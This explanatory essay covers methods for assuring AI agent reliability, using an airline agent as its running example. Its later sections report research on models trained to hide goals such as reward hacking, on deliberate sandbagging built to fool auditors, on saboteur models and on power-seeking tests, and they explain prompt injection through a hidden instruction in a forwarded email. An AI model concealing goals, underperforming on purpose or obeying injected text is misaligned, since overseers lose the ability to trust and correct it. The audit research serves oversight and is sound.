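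A developer might justify this strong prior belief by pointing to its earlier products. If all of the last $n$ met the required standard, and one again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next one will meet it is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. With eight successes that is 90%, provided the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are, and the research covered here includes no such measure for two generations of a language model.

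Littlewood describes an arrangement in which moderate evidence does support a strong claim. A complicated main system has a backup so simple that engineers can hope it contains no faults at all. Suppose testing shows that the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and experts put the chance of any fault in the backup at 1 in 100. If these are independent, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most one in a million. Showing that directly would have taken millions of trials. For the airline, the backup could be the few lines of code that check the four cancellation conditions. This would guard against forbidden cancellations but not against other errors, such as a booking for the wrong date.

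### Assumptions behind the numbers

All these calculations depend on assumptions that are easier to satisfy with a reactor's shutdown system than with an agent. The $3/n$ limit holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, the judge recognises every failure, and the test cases resemble real use.

Repeating the same tasks breaks the first of these. A perfect score on five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks would give 130 trials without a failure, which would seem to put the limit at 2.3%. But an agent like Agent A, which always succeeds on some kinds of request and always fails on others, gets the same result on all five runs of a task. The repeats therefore give no information about the kinds of request the test left out. If the 26 tasks are a random sample of those kinds, the exact formula gives a limit of about 11% on the share the agent can't handle.

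The airline's agent will also probably change before long. The model's supplier may replace it with a newer version, and the airline may revise the policy or the agent's instructions. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, each change resets the count of clean trials to zero. Suppose the airline adds a tool that merges two bookings. None of the 30,000 earlier test conversations used this tool, and adding it may also change how the agent handles old requests. A customer who wanted to add a passenger used to get a refusal, because no one could change the number of passengers. Now the agent may try to make a second booking and merge the two. If its test is automated, the airline could rerun it overnight after every change, but someone would have to write new conversations for the new tool.

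An unreliable judge weakens the limit in a way that is easy to calculate. If the judge misses a share $m$ of the failures, the test measures $p(1-m)$ instead of $p$, and the limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-m)}$$

If a judge misses half of all policy violations, 300 conversations in which it flags none are still consistent with a 2% failure rate. No number of trials can put an upper bound on the rate of a kind of failure that the judge never detects.

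The assumption about real use is probably the hardest to satisfy. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that test cases must match the mix of inputs it will receive there. They knew of no way to convert results from one environment to another. Suppose the airline's agent fails in 5% of conversations about storms and 0.1% of all others. If storms make up 1% of the test, the overall failure rate is 0.15%, and the agent has a 64% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. On a day when storms account for 60% of conversations, it will fail in 3% of them all, three times the limit that 300 trials without a failure seemed to establish.

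An engineer can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it will hold under less. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning doesn't work for software, where failures come from particular combinations of events and a small change in the input can completely change the output. An AI agent that successfully helps a furious customer with three cancelled flights may still fail with a polite customer who has had one cancelled.

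Customers can also change what they ask for in response to the agent. If a story about a funeral gets one of them a forbidden refund, others may hear of it and try the same story, so that a request that was rare in the test becomes common. A model that can tell a test from real use can also behave differently in each, even if the requests are identical.

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station shows how much it matters whether test cases represent real use. According to Littlewood, engineers ran a test on the scale of the 46,000 demands needed for 99% confidence that the failure probability was no worse than 1 in 10,000. But the test cases were not statistically representative of real demands, so they couldn't derive a reliability figure directly from the results. Experts weighed the tests together with an analysis of the code and evidence about how the software had been written. They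 accepted a claim of 1 in 1,000, ten times weaker than the original requirement, and a reassessment of the plant's overall safety found that this was enough.

### Forecasting failures that testing has missed

A test record with no failures doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. Researchers have tried to learn more from each test case by measuring this. The need is greatest for language models because so many people use them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the models are in use.

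A model can answer the same query differently each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, therefore defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. For the airline, a query might be a customer's message with its booking details, and the behaviour might be granting a forbidden refund. If the agent responds correctly to a query 99 times in 100, the query's elicitation probability is about 1%, but an ordinary test would most likely record a success.

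The next step is to see how the worst queries get worse as their number grows. Among 100 queries, the riskiest may have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and among 1,000 it may have one of 1 in 1,000. The researchers convert each probability $p$ into a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern in the highest scores. If their maximum follows a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard forms for maxima, then for high enough scores the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ falls along a straight line:

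$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. To forecast the worst of $n$ queries, they find the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed and convert it back to a probability.

In the example, going from 100 to 1,000 queries reduces $-\ln p$ by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Because $\psi$ follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase reduces $-\ln p$ by a quarter of its remaining value. The forecast is therefore about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 2% for the worst of 100,000. If the airline considers 2% too high, it can act before any customer receives the forbidden refund.

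The researchers forecast the total risk across all queries as well as the risk from the worst one. They found that the total could be high even when no single query was likely to cause the behaviour. For example, if 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Their main experiment used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers measured how likely two Claude models and their base versions were to produce a particular harmful sentence in response. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about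 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude).

The paper also reports that 72% of its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. Because the average error was large, the remaining forecasts must have missed badly, typically by a factor of more than 100. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind, and this method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Still, an airline that relied on a single forecast would have about a one-in-three chance of underestimating the worst query.

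The forecasts were more accurate when the behaviour was more common. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key word. The forecasts missed by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Another experiment tested whether assigning a model a role, such as medical assistant, would lead it to choose actions that gained it power or kept it from being switched off. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and Jones and colleagues caution that it might behave differently when free to act.

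The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, a requirement that also caused trouble at Sizewell B. Jones and colleagues studied only an increase in the number of queries, not customers who change their approach after a refusal or new uses for a model. Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. They suggest that the line would extend to billions of queries, but they did not test this.

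The probabilities are also harder to measure for an agent. In the main experiment, the researchers could calculate the probability of a fixed sentence from the model's word probabilities, which many customers of a commercial model can't see. A wrongful refund may come at the end of a dozen steps and in many different forms, so the airline would have to run each conversation repeatedly and count the failures. With 100 runs, it couldn't distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. Running 1,000 queries 100 times each would also take 100,000 conversations, more than three times as many as it takes to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 when none of them fails. Unlike that simpler test, the forecast shows which requests are most dangerous and how fast the danger grows, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of testing.

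*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses some of these problems. It proposes a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query and uses extreme value theory to forecast the highest risks. Its test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and randomly assigned 30% of the paraphrases to the evaluation. Nearly every request must therefore have appeared in both the evaluation and the set being forecast, which was only about twice as large. This test was much easier than predicting what new customers will ask.

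*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of single rare events, which could improve the inputs to the forecasts. But its method samples from the model's internal activations, so an airline with only outside access couldn't use it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the agent so that its highest risk scores fit the forecasting method more closely. An agent trained this way might not fail less often, but the airline would have a better idea of when to expect failures.

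*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers newer models, ten with public weights and two frontier models. It provokes extreme resource use and estimates how often prompts from a reference distribution would cause it. It also notes that OpenAI's simulations of real use, which estimate how common a behaviour is, become less precise when the behaviour is rare enough. These results suggest that rare failures are still a concern, but they don't show whether the error figures from the Claude 3 and 3.5 models apply to these newer models.

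### Certifying an agent by repeated sampling

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes another method, meant to give a guarantee from only 50 to 100 human checks. It asks the system each question about ten times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and ranks the groups by frequency. A person then marks whether the most common answer is right. The system's "reliability level" is the number of questions it got right divided by one more than the number of questions asked. With 95 right out of 100, it is 95/101, or 94.1%.

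The formal guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a set of answers instead of a single one. For each test question, the tester records the rank of the correct answer, which is 1 if it was the system's most common answer, 2 if it was the second most common, and so on. To cover the correct answer 90% of the time with 100 test questions, the tester sorts the ranks in ascending order and takes the 91st. If that rank is 2, the system should give its two most common answers to every new question. If a new question comes from the same source as the test questions, the rank of its correct answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places in the order, so the chance that it is no higher than the 91st rank is at least 91/101, or just over 90%.

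This argument assumes nothing about how the model works or what kinds of mistakes it makes. But the 90% is an average over all the questions and all the test samples one might have drawn. It doesn't apply separately to each kind of customer, so a system could meet it while getting every question about bereavement wrong. It also isn't a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence. A system that gets 100 out of 100 right receives a reliability level of 99.0%, while the zero-failure formula supports only a claim of at least 97.0% at 95% confidence. To receive a level of 99.99%, the system would have to answer at least 9,999 questions without a mistake, so showing that failures are very rare still takes thousands of tests.

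The guarantee can also be useless to the airline. If the only possible answers are "refund" and "no refund", a set that contains both is always correct. If a model often fails to produce the correct answer at all, the theory requires an infinitely large set, but in practice the set can contain only answers that the model gave, so it may miss the correct one. When Mouzouni tested GPT-4.1 on five benchmarks with a target of 90%, coverage was 97.6% on TruthfulQA and 95.6% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, but 83.8% on MMLU, 79.2% on a film-recommendation task and 70.7% on a coding benchmark. (The MMLU figure is about 98% in two other tables in the paper.) Mouzouni attributes the shortfalls to questions the model couldn't solve and finds coverage above 96% on the rest, but an airline can't tell beforehand which questions the model will be unable to solve.

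The reliability level also describes the most common of ten answers, while an agent normally acts on its first. Agent B succeeds on 80% of attempts at any request. If its failures all give the same wrong answer, the most common of ten answers is right about 98% of the time, with a coin toss settling ties. The airline could then advertise a reliability level of about 97% for an agent that mishandles one conversation in five. To get the higher success rate in practice, it would have to run the agent ten times on a copy of the database and carry out only the most common result.

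Mouzouni's experiments used single questions with single answers. A conversation is harder to repeat and compare, because the customer's next message depends on the agent's last one. The certificate also stops being valid when conditions change. Mouzouni lists several things that can break the guarantee, including updates to the agent, test questions chosen for their difficulty, and users who choose their questions to defeat the system. After an update, the airline needs to calibrate again with fresh data. If only the mix of questions has changed, it can reweight the old results, but it must first know how the share of each kind of question has changed.

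## Agents built so that their behaviour can be checked

Testing can only sample what an agent does, and the sample loses much of its value when the agent or its customers change. An airline can avoid part of this problem by choosing a design with checking in mind. It could use a model simple enough for its staff to read, prove mathematically that a component obeys an exact rule, or put ordinary code between an opaque model and the tools that move money.

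### Models simple enough to read

In the 1990s Rich Caruana and other researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk.

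Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients. As Caruana (2017) explains, doctors considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. A model that used this pattern to decide who needed care could have sent them home. The neural network had probably learned the pattern too. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the case, the team decided not to deploy the network even though it was accurate on test data. More testing of that kind would not have exposed the fault, because the test patients had received the same aggressive treatment.

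The team could have tried to fix the asthma error in the network, but they worried about similar errors that nobody had noticed. For instance, if pregnant women had also received extra care, the network might have underestimated their risk. The team preferred logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each fact about the patient. It had learned the same mistake about asthma, but the team could see the negative weight and change it.

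Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a more flexible kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise terms. If $p$ is the patient's probability of dying, the model has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of facts, which a doctor can view as a contour plot. Suppose a patient's predicted risk would be 10% without the asthma term, which makes the left-hand side −2.20. If the asthma term is −0.5, the total falls to −2.70 and the predicted risk to 6.3%. If an editor sets the term to zero, the prediction returns to 10%. That 10% still isn't the true risk for an untreated asthmatic, which nobody could measure without withholding treatment.

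Caruana reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that such models are often as accurate as much more complex ones. But they are not always easy for people to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that popular methods produce pairwise plots too irregular to compare with expert knowledge, and so restricts each pairwise term to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six benchmarks of tabular data, the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairwise terms and nearly as accurate as the more complex models that include them.

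### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against the common practice of adding a second model to explain an opaque one when decisions seriously affect people's lives. If the explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

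An explanation can also predict the model's output correctly while giving the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those. An airline could make the same mistake with its agent. If refunds go mostly to customers who mention a funeral, an explanatory model may identify bereavement as the cause when the agent was responding to the length of their messages.

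Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that affected a network's answer. Rudin shows two such maps for the same photograph of a dog. They look nearly identical, though one is meant to explain why the image might be a husky and the other why it might be a flute.

She recommends using a readable model from the start instead. She calls it a myth that this must reduce accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past offences. A three-rule model based only on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS surveys will contain an error ($1 - 0.99^{130}$). In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset.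 Readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm would have.

These examples come from one researcher's projects, but later work broadly supports her on tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on such data, especially when data are scarce. Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees and are harder to read than a single tree, generally do better than deep networks on tabular data, though deep networks tend to do better when data are plentiful.

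Rudin's claim doesn't carry over to an airline customer's message, because the message isn't a table with meaningful columns. "I can't make the 9:40, my mother's in hospital" may be a request to cancel or change flights, or the start of an insurance claim, depending on what else the customer has written. A model has to turn the words into meaningful features before a readable rule can use them, and that is the hard part of the task. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, where the raw inputs aren't meaningful features either, although she thinks designers can still build in some readability. No model that is readable in her sense holds an open-ended conversation nearly as well as a large language model.

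Muehlhauser's third premise, that the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent, therefore holds for the airline agent's conversations but not for many of its decisions. The policy's four cancellation conditions are already a readable model, and a neural network would not improve on them. The airline could use a language model to enter the booking reference and the reason for cancelling in a form, and let fixed rules decide. Staff could then read the decision procedure, but not how the language model filled in the form. If the language model enters a missed connection as an illness, the rules will still follow the policy, but they will treat the cancellation as one for illness.

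### What it means to prove something about a network

Formal verification can establish that a network obeys a rule even when nobody can read the network. The engineer has to supply an input region $X$, which is the set of inputs the claim covers, and a specification $S$, the set of acceptable outputs. The claim to prove about the network $f$ is

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \in S$$

A verification program searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $S$. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the claim for every input in $X$, including those no tester would have tried.

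A tiny network might have one input $x$ and the output $y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, called a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. Say the region is all numbers from −1 to 1 and the specification is $y \le 1$. When $x$ is positive, only the first ReLU is active, so $y = x$. When $x$ is negative, only the second is active, so $y = -x$. When $x$ is zero, $y$ is zero. In each case $y$ is at most 1, so checking these three cases proves that the specification holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

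The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that avoids most of these cases. It starts with a trial solution that may break some of the ReLU equations, then fixes the broken ones one at a time. Only when it has repaired the same ReLU five times does it split the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU active and one with it inactive. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

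They applied it to 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out bad advice between the tested points.

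Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. For another property, about distant and slower aircraft, their program proved 41 cases in a total of 110 hours and ran out of time on four. The program also found counterexamples to one property on 35 networks. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice, so the error was in the specification. The proofs also had a small gap, because the program used rounded arithmetic and rounding could have affected a result.

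### How far proofs have come

Verification programs have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the claim in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The time limit for each collision-avoidance problem was 116 seconds. Some of the networks were far larger than those of 2017, but the claims about them were usually narrow.

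| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | What the program tries to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on turns | 13,000 | Ten rules over ranges of positions and speeds |
| safeNLP | Sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a region around a sentence and its paraphrases |
| ViT | Labels small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
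| VGGNet16 | Labels photographs | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change slightly |

The ViT networks are transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but the benchmark's designers cut them to two or three layers to make them easier to verify. Developers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this tends to lower its accuracy. One such network labelled 84% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and the winning program could certify 66% of the answers against changes of up to 2/255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled 57% correctly, with 35% certified. These networks show the trade-off between accuracy and checkability that Rudin denies for data in tables.

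A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The winning program had one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or missing its counterexample, and the fourth-placed program had 94. A team at Stony Brook University built the second-placed program in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so some of the proofs now come from AI-written software. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the program that produced them.

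safeNLP shows how little these results yet say about language. Another model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box around their numbers, and asked for a proof that the small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. But nobody verified the model that did the converting, and a customer's own paraphrase may fall outside the box.

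*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and covers the whole of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. It tries to prove that the model's choice of next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when the numbers that represent an input change very slightly. For the largest changes it reports, it succeeded on 20 of 50 samples. Even those changes may be too small to turn the input into any other sentence. Today's leading models are much larger, and verifying even simple properties of a network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Verification programs that scale to large networks therefore usually can't prove every true claim, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains.

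### Why a refund limit suits a tool and not a model

Suppose the airline wants a guarantee that it never refunds more than the fare. It can write the refund tool like this:

```
refund(booking, amount):
    if amount <= 0 or refunded[booking] + amount > fare[booking]:
        reject the request
    else:
        refunded[booking] = refunded[booking] + amount
        pay(card[booking], amount)
```

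Let $F$ be the fare and $r$ the total refunded so far. At the start $r = 0$, so $r \le F$. If $r \le F$ before a request for an amount $a$, the tool either rejects the request and leaves $r$ unchanged, or accepts it because $r + a \le F$. The total is therefore still within the limit afterwards and, by induction, after any number of requests. This proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so the limit holds even if the model makes mistakes or a thief controls it.

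The proof assumes that the recorded fare is right, that money can leave only through this tool, and that the tool handles one request at a time. If two requests for \$200 on a \$300 fare run at once, both may read a previous total of zero, and the airline pays \$400. Programmers have standard ways to prevent this, but they have to remember to use them.

Now consider the same claim about the model itself: that no conversation will ever lead it to request too large a refund. At each step a language model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$ and a probability

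$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probability of each token is always greater than zero. If the software samples from the whole vocabulary, then in exact arithmetic every possible request has some chance of appearing, including a refund of a million dollars. Training therefore cannot guarantee that such a model will never make a forbidden request. The airline could make the software always choose the most probable token, but it would then need to prove that these choices never produce the forbidden request in any conversation. It could not test every message individually, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ messages of 100 tokens. There is also no obvious set of similar messages to verify together, as there is for photographs, where small changes in the pixels leave the subject the same. "Cancel it" and "don't cancel it" differ by one word but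 have opposite meanings, and two polite requests for the same refund may have no words in common.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, make a similar point about an agent that must never approve a loan above a customer's debt limit. Network verification deals with single networks, while this rule concerns an agent's behaviour over many steps. Model checking, which explores all the states a system can reach, handles many steps, but it needs an exact description of how each state leads to the next, and agents that run on language models don't have one.

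### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which would extend proof from components to an AI system's effects on the world. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may show that the probability of harm is below a set limit, rather than that harm is impossible.

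For the airline, the specification might be that no stranded passenger loses a valid ticket without an alternative. This is much closer to what the airline wants than a limit on refunds. But to prove that the agent meets this specification, someone must describe mathematically how storms, connecting flights, hotel bookings and desperate customers behave. If the description treats every flight as either operating or cancelled, the proof can be valid and still not cover a passenger whose flight remains "delayed" for two days.

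A supporter could reply that every safety argument depends on some model of the world, and that critics can at least find the gaps in a mathematical one. Engineers could also give the model wide margins of uncertainty. This seems reasonable for a narrow physical process, such as keeping a chemical reactor below a certain temperature. It is less convincing for an agent that talks to people, because nobody has a trustworthy mathematical model of how people will respond. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe proposals for guaranteed safe AI as "speculative" in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*.

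### An opaque model inside checked code

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the engineering of critical systems, some of which must fail no more than once in a billion demands. Testing alone can't show that a system is this reliable, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can't feasibly understand learned models that well at present, so they recommend treating the model as an unreliable part and surrounding it with simpler parts that can detect its errors and stop them from causing harm. Engineers have long done something similar with commercial software of uncertain origin that they had to include in critical systems.

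They call this the dependability perspective, and contrast it with trying to make the model itself trustworthy through training, fine-tuning and internal safeguards. An airline can do both, but the two approaches differ in how much its safety argument depends on the model. If code outside the model enforces the refund limit, the argument that the limit will hold doesn't depend on the model at all.

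This approach needs a safety requirement clear enough for a guard to detect when the system violates it. It works best when the guard can get the information it needs without AI. This is hard for a self-driving car, because a guard that prevents collisions needs the positions of other cars, and the car usually relies on learned models to detect them. The airline's guard can read the fare and the booking date from a database, but it may have to interpret a doctor's letter to decide whether insurance covers a passenger's illness. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using layers of guards for such cases. A guard that uses some AI would have simpler or different guards around it, down to conventional code that engineers can fully check. For example, a small model might interpret the letter, while fixed code limits what the airline can pay based on it.

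Checked code can also control which information may influence an action. For example, a passenger might forward a hotel's email to show when she can travel, and the email might contain a hidden instruction for the agent to issue a travel voucher to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and may follow instructions that appear in the data.

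CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates the two. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "find the booking, get the new travel date from the email, search for flights on that date". Another model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and returns the date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the airline's rules before it calls a tool. Since the program has no step for issuing a voucher, nothing in the email can add one. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks and injection attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection.

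CaMeL's guarantee covers the sequence of steps and the flow of data, but not whether the data is true. A dishonest email can still supply a false date, so the agent may search for the wrong flights. CaMeL also trusts the user's request. That suits a personal assistant, which should protect its user. But the user of the airline's agent is a customer who may be trying to get a forbidden refund, so the airline needs limits that apply to every request.

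Suppose the airline puts the refund tool around its agent, along with the code described earlier, which checks the four cancellation conditions. A passenger has paid \$420 for a ticket. If the model adds a zero and submits a request for \$4,200, the tool rejects it. If the model submits the \$420 request twice, the second request fails. But the refund limit blocks some payments that the airline owes. A passenger entitled to \$420 plus a \$60 baggage fee would get only \$420, unless a programmer had included fees in the limit.

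Now suppose the passenger has two insured tickets at that price, one to Denver and one to Chicago, and falls ill before the Denver trip. She asks the agent to cancel the Denver ticket, but it mistakenly cancels the Chicago one, which she needs for her sister's wedding next month. Every check passes because the insurance covers illness, the passenger hasn't flown, and the refund equals the fare. But she has lost her seat on a flight that may now be full or cost twice as much.

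The limit also applies to each booking separately, so an agent that wrongly refunds 1,000 tickets at \$420 each costs the airline \$420,000 even though no refund exceeds its fare. The airline could add a cap of \$50,000 a day and prove that the model's errors can't cost more than that in refunds each day. But on the day of a storm, the cap would stop the agent after 119 refunds, with hundreds of passengers still waiting for theirs.

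## Reading the internals and reasoning of opaque models

Checked code can stop an opaque agent from paying too much, but it can't show why the agent cancelled the Chicago ticket instead of the Denver one. To find that out, someone has to examine the numbers the model computed or read the reasoning it wrote before it acted. Muehlhauser's second premise was that such inspection gives people more ways to check a system. Researchers have tested this idea by hiding something in a model that wasn't designed to be readable and asking other people to find it.

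### Searching for a planted goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it when questioned. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or aiming for whatever earns a high score in training, whether or not it serves the user. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

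The result shows that people can sometimes uncover a goal that a model doesn't reveal when asked. But one game with four teams isn't enough to establish which tools led to the teams' success. The game also included no models without hidden goals that were built to look suspicious, so it didn't test whether the teams would wrongly conclude that a model had one.

To compare tools more systematically, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. The researchers repeated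 this 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding any one of three tools that don't look inside the model raised that rate. The best addition overall, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, raised it to 58.0%. Two similar tools, one that made the model write the user's next message and one that supplied the opening words of the model's answer, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

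Tools that read or altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, did worse. On the models easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One of these tools, meant to make models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have.

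How well a tool works depends heavily on the behaviour being investigated. Some models criticised AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. For one of these, chat alone exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, while a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts raised this to 8. Other models gave only praise to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Tools for reading the model's internals did not help with this behaviour, but the investigator found it in up to 15 of 16 runs by making the model write user messages, in which it invented users from Anthropic. An airline agent that was lenient only with travel agents might be just as hard to catch in ordinary test conversations.

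These figures depend on the investigator as well as the tools. In one case the concept tool pointed directly to competitive programming problems, a strong clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same evidence. The models' faults were also trained in deliberately, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training may leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops by accident. If so, the inside tools performed worse despite having an advantage.

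Another blind test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to outside methods. It studied models that hide their abilities during tests. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The other three did not, but had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were deliberately underperforming, using records of the models' answers, new prompts and probes. A probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and flags the model when the total is high.

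The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and accusing all three innocent ones. Black-box methods failed because the team that built the underperforming models had trained them to imitate a genuinely weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. A probe correctly flagged one underperforming model on many tasks, but the innocent models' odd habits also triggered it, and the investigators didn't know which results to trust.

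The investigators then had another 80 person-hours in which they could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a task restored the hidden ability in both underperforming models. It sometimes improved the other models too, so the investigators still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing hidden underperformance, but not as a reliable way to detect it. They also caution that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a detection rate.

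Audits do better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models that were trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, without wrongly flagging two that weren't saboteurs. An earlier automated auditor, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations at once.

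### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than the ability to ask a system questions. They distinguish several levels of access, which the table applies to the airline's agent.

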